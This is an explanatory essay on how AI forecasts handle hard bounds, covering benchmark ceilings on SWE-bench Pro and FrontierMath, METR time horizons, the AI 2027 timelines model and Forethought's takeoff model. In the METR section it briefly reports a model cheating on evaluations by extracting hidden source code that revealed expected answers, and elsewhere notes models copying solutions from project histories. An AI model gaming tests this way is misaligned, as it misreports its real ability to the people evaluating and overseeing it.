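Ge and colleagues also fitted a more detailed model that multiplies a base capability by a factor for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers began training models specifically for reasoning with o1-preview in September 2024. In the main version, each component follows its own S-shaped curve. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. This version had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 2,875 for one in which both components grow exponentially. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-shaped curves grows exponentially at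 first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last one does.

Ge and colleagues put wide priors on the parameters, so data could move the ceiling a long way. But a product of two S-shaped curves always has a ceiling, so the model gives zero probability to there being none. It also has no term for a third breakthrough. They say that their model assumes progress will plateau without one, and that only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect one. A pure exponential, by contrast, gives zero probability to any levelling off. Ge and colleagues offer their model as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

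### What "broken" means on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro tests programming ability with 731 public tasks from the histories of real software projects. A model has to add a feature so that the code passes new tests without breaking what already works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark whose problems had leaked into training data. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

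The best reported score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even though Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, refers to a "noise ceiling" of about 70%. A forecaster might take that ceiling to mean that no model can score above 70%.

The audit began with an automated filter that flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then examined these under human supervision and identified 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Experienced software engineers, with five assigned to each task, identified 249 (34.1%). The four kinds of fault affect scores differently.

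| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests require details that the prompt doesn't specify | A correct solution fails unless it happens to match those details |
| The prompt omits a requirement that the hidden tests check | A reasonable solution fails unless the model guesses the requirement |
| The prompt is misleading or contradicts the tests | A model that follows the prompt is likely to fail |
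| The tests check too little of the feature | An incomplete solution can pass |

A task is "broken" if its result is unreliable evidence of ability. A system may still pass a broken task, and tests that check too little even raise scores.

A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was inadequate test coverage, so at least 36 of those passes must have been on tasks with a different main fault. The agents found fewer broken tasks, but their counts lead to the same conclusion, with at least 56 passes on broken tasks and only about 30 tasks with inadequate coverage.

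The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. According to Hyrax, the coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor blocked those histories and restricted internet access.

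If 30% of tasks are broken and a model can pass a share b of them, its highest possible score is:

70% + 30% × b

The ceiling is 70% only if b is exactly zero. Assuming so is the same mistake as fixing a growth rate at a single value in a compute forecast. A forecaster who knew only that 30% of the tasks were broken should have treated b as uncertain and put the ceiling between 70% and 100%. From the score of 80.3%, the forecaster could then have inferred that b was at least 0.34, and higher if the model had failed any of the sound tasks.

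### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

A faulty question can limit scores more firmly in mathematics, where a marker usually compares an answer with a single correct one. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems written by mathematicians, and its hardest section, Tier 4, is research-level. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best Tier 4 score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025.

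In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the old Tier 4 set, correcting 12 of the original 50 problems and removing 7. If no system could have received credit for any of those 19, the highest possible score on the old set would have been 62%.

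That limit came from the test, so Epoch AI could remove it by fixing the test. According to its changelog for *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it had already done this on a small scale in January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, and when Epoch AI regraded the existing answers, it found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem.

QbitAI reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026. The corrections explain little of the rise from the 5% scored by the best system of July 2025. Even if that system had failed all 19 faulty problems, it would have scored only about 8% on the other 31.

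In July 2025, a forecaster could reasonably have expected AI systems to score below 50% on research mathematics until the end of 2026. That expectation would have been wrong, but data could have corrected it if it had been a median or a soft bound rather than a hard bound at 50%.

### Did forecasters give the outcome zero probability?

A forecast can be much too low without setting a hard upper bound. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

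The 14% was a central estimate, not an upper limit. A forecaster whose median is 14% sees a 50% chance of a higher score. The institute's summary reports no probability for a score of 33% in 2026, so it provides no evidence that the panel thought such a score impossible. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

A forecast of zero is especially hard to defend because the test was so small. According to a reader's comment under the post, the relevant set had 15 problems, and the leading models had each solved one when the panel was asked. GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecaster who was certain that the best system would have a 14% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, should still have given it about a 5% chance of solving five or more by luck alone. Uncertainty about the system's ability would normally have raised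 that figure.

Forecasters underestimate progress on some benchmarks but not others. In a review of predictions for 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. It was fairly close on two other benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters relied on a sense that the benchmark would be hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend.

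Sometimes the question itself imposes a hard bound. Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives each numerical question a range, and each end of the range can be open or closed. Every forecast must give zero probability to values beyond a closed end, but forecasters can assign a single probability to everything beyond an open end.

A benchmark score can't fall outside 0% to 100%, so a forecasting question can correctly close its range at those ends. If the range for SWE-bench Pro had closed at 70%, every forecaster would have had to give a score of 80.3% zero probability, whatever they believed. With an open end at 70%, a forecaster could have put 5% on higher scores, but could not have distinguished 71% from 99%. A zero in a published forecast may therefore reflect the question's format rather than the forecaster's opinion.

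### Time horizons beyond the longest tasks

METR's time horizons have a limit that comes from the available tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and estimates how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data using this formula as a baseline:

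log odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A system's ability is α, and its log odds fall by β each time the task length doubles. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log odds are zero, or 2^(α/β). Estimating it well requires shorter tasks that the system usually completes and longer tasks that it usually fails.

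METR's current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people 8 hours or longer, and the longest take about 30 hours (METR, 2026). When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

In a simplified example where the only useful evidence comes from ten 20-hour tasks and β is 0.6, six successes give a horizon of 32 hours, seven give 53 and eight give 99. One more success can therefore nearly double the estimate.

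If the system completes all ten, the formula gives no finite estimate, because a longer horizon always fits better, though the improvement soon becomes negligible. Ten successes favour a horizon of 1,000 hours over one of 100 by a factor of about 7, but favour 10,000 over 1,000 by a factor of only 1.3. The result is strong evidence that the horizon is well above 20 hours but weak evidence of how far above, as with the meter that shows 10 for anything higher. The forecaster's estimate of how far above therefore depends largely on the prior. A forecaster whose prior had a hard ceiling at 16 hours would be mistaking the limit of METR's tasks for a limit on AI systems.

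Analysis choices also matter more near the top of the scale. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values that works much like a prior. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

Cheating is a further problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

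Extrapolating past 30 hours also requires an assumption about how difficulty increases with task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve and got better predictions on held-out tasks. Difficulty for AI systems barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks must continue the same line. They also note that METR relied on experts' estimates for the 29% of existing tasks that had no valid human timings.

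METR has since changed its methods. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used only five tasks to test capabilities, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

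Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. It also reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but a long time horizon on coding tasks may not carry over to work whose quality is harder to check.

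## Forecasting takeoff: fixed dates and fixed distances

If AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI, each improvement could help produce the next one sooner. Forecasters call this phase takeoff, and takeoff speed is how fast AI improves during it. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasts of its speed depend heavily on assumptions. Two models from 2025 contain opposite kinds of bound. One uses a curve on which AI abilities become infinite by a fixed date. The other limits how far AI software can ever improve.

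### A curve that ends after 45 months

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the first model alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding in March 2027 and far surpasses humans at every mental task about a year later. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first step, a "superhuman coder", will arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model forecasts when takeoff starts rather than how fast it proceeds.

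The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons. It starts with a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. On an exponential curve, every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. On what Lifland and Jurkovic call the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.65. The time needed for n doublings is then:

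4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n is, the total stays below 45 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Solving for the horizon gives:

horizon after t months = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

At 45 months the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The formula gives no sensible answer for later dates. In general, the time until the curve ends is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, which here is 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

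These are months of progress at the pace of 2024. The model also assumes that AI increasingly helps with research, so each calendar month brings more than a month of progress and the end comes sooner. Without that help, the 45 months would run from the spring of 2025 to around the end of 2028.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A central complaint of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which a computational physicist published as titotal in June 2025, is that the starting horizon of 15 minutes doesn't appear in the calculation of the end date. With the same doubling time and the same 10% reduction, an AI system that could do only a nanosecond of human work would still reach an infinite horizon within 45 months.

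A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed at mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The table shows why the most likely date barely depends on the starting point. It gives the months needed, before any help from AI, to reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland took as their median requirements for a superhuman coder. It assumes 2,000 working hours per year.

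| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter (months) | Constant doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 29 | 45 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 37 | 73 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 44.6 | 206 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 44.8 | 234 |

Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times lower, adds about 13 years to each exponential forecast but only 8 to 15 months to the superexponential ones. It also makes the required horizon almost irrelevant in the superexponential forecasts, which reach a horizon of 10 years about a week after one of 1.5 months.

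Lifland and his colleagues replied that the test shouldn't lower the starting horizon without also lengthening the first doubling time, because they think doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. If 4.5 months is right for a system with a 15-minute horizon, a less capable system should take longer. Extending the curve back to 15 nanoseconds on that basis gives a first doubling time of about 16 years, and an infinite horizon after about 163 years instead of 45 months.

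That is a good answer to the test, since nobody who believed in the curve would combine a 15-nanosecond horizon with a 4.5-month doubling time. But it doesn't change the forecast for 2025. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon still becomes infinite after 45 months of progress.

### How hard was the date?

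The model as a whole had no fixed latest date. Lifland gave the superexponential curve a 45% probability and Jurkovic gave it 40%. They put most of the rest on the exponential curve, and 10% on a curve where each doubling takes longer than the last. More than half of the simulations followed these other two curves, which the lower starting point in the nanosecond test delayed by many years, so the median moved much more than the most likely date.

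Lifland and Jurkovic were also uncertain about the first doubling time. Their 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months puts the end of the superexponential curve 25 to 90 months away. Their distribution for the doubling time has a long tail with no maximum, so even this curve has no date by which it must end in every simulation.

New measurements of the doubling time therefore move the date. METR's 80% horizon for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 26 minutes. Growth since the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February implied a doubling time of about seven months. A forecaster who used that doubling time in the curve would get an infinite horizon after 70 months, a delay of more than two years.

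The original model, however, set the 10% reduction as a single value with no uncertainty, like the growth rates in Bio Anchors, so no data could move it to another value. A 5% reduction would double the time to an infinite horizon, from 45 months to 90, and a 15% reduction would cut it to 30.

Suppose a forecaster fixed the first doubling at exactly 4.5 months and the reduction at 10%. The superexponential curve would then rule out a finite horizon after 45 months, so a single finite measurement after that point would reduce the curve's probability to zero and shift its 45% to the other two. A forecaster who had believed only in the superexponential curve would have no valid posterior, like the listener in the first section who was sure the die had four or six sides and heard "13".

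Before then, the curves are hard to tell apart. After 12 months of progress, the superexponential curve predicts a horizon of 115 minutes and the exponential one 95 minutes, but an exponential with a slightly shorter doubling time, about 4.1 months, would also give 115. The gap is obvious by 24 months, when the superexponential curve predicts about 38 hours and the exponential one about 10 hours.

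titotal made a similar point by fitting two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both had three adjustable parameters, both grew faster than exponentially, and they matched the data about equally well. One was the *AI 2027* type of curve with a reduction of 8.4%, and predicted an infinite horizon by 2030. The other predicted a horizon of a few months. The historical data could not choose between them, so the forecast depended on the reasons for preferring one shape.

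### Why should the horizon become infinite?

Lifland and Jurkovic argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this, especially for AI systems that learn from large amounts of data, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might complete a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job usually needs an experienced professional. One of the original arguments was that companies are releasing models sooner after training. titotal pointed out that this implied slower growth rather than faster, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

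In their reply, Lifland and his colleagues conceded that their original thinking on this was underdeveloped. But they concluded, for two main reasons, that they should have given the superexponential curve more than 45%.

Their first reason is based on the definition of a time horizon. If an AI system eventually outperforms humans on tasks of every length, it will pass the 80% mark at every length, and its horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if AI reaches an infinite horizon with a finite amount of computation, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

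A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligent system is finite, so its horizon could grow from 10 years to 10,000 and beyond without ever becoming infinite. Part of this disagreement is about what the horizon measures. If it measures task difficulty, there will always be a harder task. If it compares AI with humans, an infinite horizon means only that AI succeeds often enough at everything humans can do. METR's measure is closer to a comparison with humans. But even if the horizon does become infinite, its growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, and successive doublings need not shorten by the same fraction.

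The second reason concerns the skills that long tasks require, such as planning, dividing up work, and noticing mistakes. A system that can do these things reliably for 100 years of work may need little extra to do them for 500, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge. This is plausible, but it too gives little indication of the exact rate.

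In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Lifland describes one sign that would support the theory. He expects success rates to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, as planning and error correction improve. In the formula that Nguyen and Fithian used for time horizons, the horizon becomes infinite if the decline flattens completely while the system still succeeds at short tasks more than half the time. Lifland adds that the flattening doesn't seem to be happening yet.

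### How the forecast changed

The critique also uncovered an error in how the code estimated how much AI helps researchers. Correcting it delayed Lifland's median for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with the other corrections and improvements made after the model's release, this moved his median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic $500 each.

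Lifland's May 2025 update also made the reduction uncertain. By then he gave the horizon about a 90% chance of eventually growing faster than exponentially, but in many simulations it grew exponentially first. titotal found little justification for this delayed change. Lifland has since explained that he expects the effect to become substantial for tasks that take weeks or months, where planning and error correction matter more.

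In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* models with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

The new model measures progress in effective compute, which does the same job as the original model's months of progress at the 2024 pace. Each doubling requires a certain number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, and the next requires that number multiplied by a factor d. With d below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after the first requirement divided by (1 − d). If the first doubling takes 0.4 OOMs, for example, the distance to an infinite horizon is:

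- 4 OOMs if d is 0.90, equivalent to the original 10% reduction
- 5 OOMs if d is 0.92, the median that Lifland chose for the new model
- 40 OOMs if d is 0.99

If d is 1 or more, the horizon never becomes infinite. One user set d to exactly 1 in the model's online version and got a forecast of 2042 for the automation of coding.

When d is below 1, the curve ends after a fixed amount of progress, as in the original model, and AI developers may make that progress quickly or slowly. Lifland told AXRP that spending on chips and the number of researchers can't keep growing at recent rates, so progress could slow in a few years if AI hasn't automated much of the work by then. If it has, progress could speed up.

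By August 2026 he gave about a 90% probability to superexponential growth, with a wide spread of values for d. If d is 0.99, the curve is technically superexponential, but after 16 doublings the next one still takes about 85% as much compute as the first. The curve would look almost exponential over the range that matters for automating coding.

Lifland chose d by estimating how hard different doublings would be, then checking what those estimates implied for the curve. He gave some weight to how well the curve fits past data, but said his belief in eventual superexponential growth is "not really sensitive to the past data". This is because his argument concerns systems far more capable than any METR has measured. Several more years of exponential growth might therefore change his mind very little, even though the model could fit them.

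### A feedback loop with a ceiling

A model in which AI improves itself can also predict infinite progress by a fixed date unless some assumption prevents it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, prevents it with a ceiling on how good AI software can become.

The model starts once AI can fully automate AI research. Davidson and Houlden take this to mean that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. These systems improve the company's software, which includes algorithms, training data and methods of using a trained model. Better software provides more and better AI researchers, who improve it further. The model holds the amount of computing hardware constant. Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff also included hardware research, rising spending and the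 gradual automation of tasks.

Three parameters have the most influence on the result:

- **Initial speed-up.** Full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research, r.** Each doubling of the total research done so far makes software double r times, where r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Distance to the limit.** Software can improve by another 6 to 16 OOMs, with a median of 11.

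A fourth parameter, p, reflects the difficulty of using more researchers at once. If the number of researchers doubles overnight, the pace of progress doubles p times, and the median of p is 0.3. Each doubling of software then multiplies the time needed for the next by:

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With the median values, the multiplier is 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, so each doubling takes about 3.4% less time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. An eightfold speed-up cuts that to 0.375 months, or about 11 days. If nothing else changed, software would become infinitely good after:

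0.375 / 0.034 ≈ 11 months

This is the same calculation that gave 45 months for the *AI 2027* curve. To prevent an infinite result, the model reduces r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. Progress accelerates until r falls below 1, then slows.

The simulations give a 57% chance of at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten years' worth. A year's worth is the total progress from hardware and software in a typical recent year. Software has provided about half of that total, so the AI researchers would have to achieve six years of software progress to match three years of total progress. Forethought estimates about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the median in the forecast behind *AI 2027*.

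### How the ceiling limits the result

Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden count each order of magnitude (OOM) between current software and the limit as one year's worth of progress. Ten years' worth of progress is therefore possible only if the limit is at least 10 OOMs away. Their prior on the distance is uniform from 6 to 16 OOMs, so the chance that the limit is that far away is 60%. Whatever the other parameters are, the probability of ten years' worth of progress through software alone can't exceed 60%, even if AI has centuries to achieve it.

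The summary of Forethought's paper describes all the distributions as log-uniform, which would put more probability on shorter distances and make the maximum 48%. But the detailed section specifies a uniform distribution for the distance, which matches the stated median of 11. The table compares the two distributions and shows the effect of a higher ceiling.

| Prior on the distance to the limit | Chance that it exceeds 10 OOMs | Chance that it exceeds 16 OOMs |
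|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 6 to 16 OOMs (used in the model) | 60% | 0 |
| Log-uniform, 6 to 16 OOMs | 48% | 0 |
| Uniform, 6 to 30 OOMs | 83% | 58% |
| Log-uniform, 6 to 30 OOMs | 68% | 39% |

The last column matters for one of the paper's main conclusions, that AI progress won't be 30 times as fast over a full year unless research finds a very different approach. Thirty years of progress would require 30 OOMs of room, but the prior stops at 16, so no simulation could produce it. Davidson and Houlden do explain that such a jump would need either a limit 30 OOMs away or a new approach, and they think a new approach is more likely. Their conclusion is therefore a judgement about limits, and the simulations add no evidence for it.

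The ceiling also slows progress long before software reaches it, because r starts to fall with the first doubling. The next table varies only the distance, with every other parameter at its median. Each year's worth of progress takes eight doublings of software, since software doubles four times a year at the recent pace and provides half of total progress.

| Distance to the limit (OOMs) | Years' worth of progress in the first year | Months needed for the first year's worth |
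|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
| No limit | Infinite after 11 months | 2.7 |

Raising the highest distance from 16 to 30 OOMs adds only a year and a half of progress to the first year's total. Removing the limit entirely makes a far greater difference. This is a reason to include a limit even if nobody knows where it is, since without one the median values imply something impossible within a year.

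The slowdown near the limit also makes the chance of ten years' progress on any useful timescale much lower than 60%. With the median parameters and a limit 11 OOMs away, software would be doubling about once every 14 million years by the time it had made ten years' progress. Even with a limit 16 OOMs away, a doubling at that point would take about five years. Ten years' progress within a year therefore requires a larger initial speed-up or better returns, as well as a sufficiently distant limit.

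Davidson and Houlden say that the assumption of a steady fall in r could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the limit if many improvements require experiments too large for the available hardware, or stay high until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. Where the limit lies and how progress slows on the way to it are separate assumptions, so widening the prior on the first leaves the second unchanged.

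### Where the 6 and the 16 came from

Nobody has measured the limit, so Davidson and Houlden estimated it in two parts. They first estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning. If training the first AI that can automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, and that AI then performs as well as a human expert when using the same amount of computation, human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as the AI's training. That is a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, which they widened to a range of 2 to 6.

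They then listed ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in humans.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
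| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between minds | 3 to 10 times |

Some of these are better supported than others. The first is based on research into how much data a neural network of a given size should be trained on. By that standard, a brain with about 10¹⁴ connections receives far too little data, because people don't live long enough. A separate calculation for the paper gives a possible saving of 4.5 OOMs, assuming that brains and artificial networks follow the same rule. For several of the others, Davidson and Houlden say only that the size of the saving is hard to know.

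Multiplying all the low figures gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 14. They thought 14 extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the first gap of 2 to 6 OOMs gives the final range of 6 to 16. Without the reduction, the range would have been 6 to 20, and a uniform prior over it would give a 71% chance that the limit is more than 10 OOMs away.

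However, adding up the ends of the ranges doesn't make every total between them equally likely. The total reaches 6 or 20 OOMs only if every gain is at the same end of its range. If each gain were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total would average about 13 OOMs, with roughly a 95% chance of exceeding 10 and a 5% chance of exceeding 16. Overlap between the gains would lower these figures, but the flat prior would still be a cautious summary of several guesses, not a result that follows from the list.

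An earlier note, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), started from a future model trained with 10²⁹ operations, ten times as many. It gave a range of 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12, and said that other kinds of improvement could raise this. No law of physics sets the limit on software, despite the title, but the note used physics for computer chips. It estimated that chip technology and production could together add about 11 OOMs using energy available on Earth, or 20 using all the Sun's energy. A takeoff that also improved and built hardware could therefore go far beyond the 16 OOMs in the software model.

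### Is the range too high or too narrow?

Historical evidence gives little support for a range this high. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the largest gain they could find was about 2 OOMs over three years, in the efficiency of training a system as good as GPT-2. Even the bottom of their range is three times as many OOMs. They answer that some of the possible improvements on the brain could exceed their upper estimates. They may be right, but this answer relies on the same kind of judgement as the rest of the list.

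Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubted in 2025 that a software-driven takeoff would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress. A prior that starts at 6 OOMs gives zero probability to a limit on software that close to the first fully automated researchers. It doesn't rule out their view altogether, because disappointing returns could also cut takeoff short. The prior gives about a 42% chance that r is below 1, in which case progress slows from the first doubling onwards.

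The top of the range has the opposite problem. Davidson and Houlden say their model assumes smooth progress and leaves out the chance that superhuman AI finds a very different approach or that the current approach stops working soon after full automation. They therefore expect it to underestimate extreme outcomes in both directions. They also call the limit a massive remaining uncertainty and let readers enter their own values online. So the range is best understood as a working assumption, though the published probabilities are still zero for everything outside it.

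They tested one set of alternative values themselves, in a version where AI takes over research gradually. This version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve, so they raised the range to 9–19 OOMs. They also raised the median of r from 1.2 to 1.7. The chance of ten years' progress in one year was 32%, up from 17% in the matching run of the main version. They judged this consistent with their overall conclusion, although it nearly doubles the probability of the most dramatic outcome they report.

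The estimate of r also depends on the limit. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and raised it to 1.7 after adjusting for better capabilities, constant hardware and other differences. They then assumed that the limit was 10 OOMs away and that r would fall by 0.17 for each OOM of progress, which lowered r from 1.7 to about 1.2 by 2030. With a limit 30 OOMs away, the same method would have given about 1.5. Someone who raises the limit in the model should therefore raise r as well.

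### What measurements from 2026 can show

METR's time horizons are evidence about how fast AI progresses before full automation. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling is a straight line, and an upward bend means the doubling time is getting shorter. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looks for acceleration in METR's 50% horizons and in a combined index of mathematics benchmarks.

An upward bend could have several causes, however. AI may be helping researchers, but companies have also been adding chips and staff, and the horizon may grow faster than exponentially even with steady inputs. To measure self-improvement, an analyst would have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of these other causes.

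Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports the superexponential curve more directly. It argues that progress on large software tasks with easily checked results is already well into the superexponential phase, because an AI system that keeps finding and fixing its own mistakes can continue almost indefinitely. On many other tasks, poor judgement and unnoticed errors still hold AI back. The claim fits Lifland's theory, but it covers only work that is unusually easy to check.

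Progress before full automation is also evidence about the speed afterwards. Lifland told AXRP that he sees the two as closely linked. If AI automates coding early, that suggests each advance takes less computation and research than expected, and the same may be true of later advances. Measurements from 2026 can therefore change a forecast of takeoff speed even though takeoff hasn't begun.

They are much weaker evidence of how far software can improve. In the calculation with median parameters, the first year's worth of progress after full automation takes about 2.7 months, and moving the limit from 6 to 30 OOMs away changes that by only about three days. The returns to research, r, also change slowly. Over that first year's worth of progress, r would fall from 1.2 to 1.09 if the limit were 11 OOMs away, and to 1.16 if it were 30 OOMs away. Telling those limits apart would require measuring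 r to within a few hundredths, but Forethought's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

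## Whether Cromwell's rule requires every feasible outcome to stay open

Davidson and Houlden discussed the possibility of a software limit 30 orders of magnitude away, but gave it zero probability. That was a mistake according to Cromwell's rule, Dennis Lindley's advice to give probability 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. Taken literally, the rule also advises against a prior that excludes negative neutrino masses, since a negative mass is logically possible. Few physicists would want to give up that bound, so it matters exactly what Lindley advised and how good his reasons were.

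### What Lindley asked for

The name comes from a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650. He wanted the Church to stop supporting the return of Charles II. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, he asked its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken" in believing they were acting on the word of God.

In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) proposed Cromwell's rule that if a quantity has a finite number of possible values, none of them should have probability zero. He presented the rule as an addition to Bayesian theory, because the ordinary rules of probability permit zeros. For continuous quantities, he suggested either that the density should never be zero or that no open set (for most purposes, no interval) should have probability zero.

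He made an exception for logic, and his example was the millionth digit of π. A long and accurate calculation can establish that digit, after which the other nine have probability zero. Somebody who hasn't done the calculation can reasonably give each digit a probability of one in ten, although nine of them are logically impossible. The exception therefore covers only what a person has proved or worked out, not every logical truth.

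Lindley later gave the rule its best-known illustration in his book *Making Decisions*. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes his advice to leave a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise, he warned, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change your mind.

The 1980 paper also shows how hard it is to obey the rule completely. Suppose a scientist is certain that each digit in a sequence is a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. After 100 zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being a 1. If the scientist instead treats the chance of a 1 as unknown, with a uniform prior, 100 zeros reduce the probability of a 1 to 1 in 102. But if the digits alternate between 0 and 1, this model still gives each digit a probability of about 50%, because it assigns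 zero probability to any influence of one digit on the next. Allowing for that influence fixes the problem with alternating digits but leaves a similar one for a repeating pattern of three, and every further extension still excludes some more complicated pattern.

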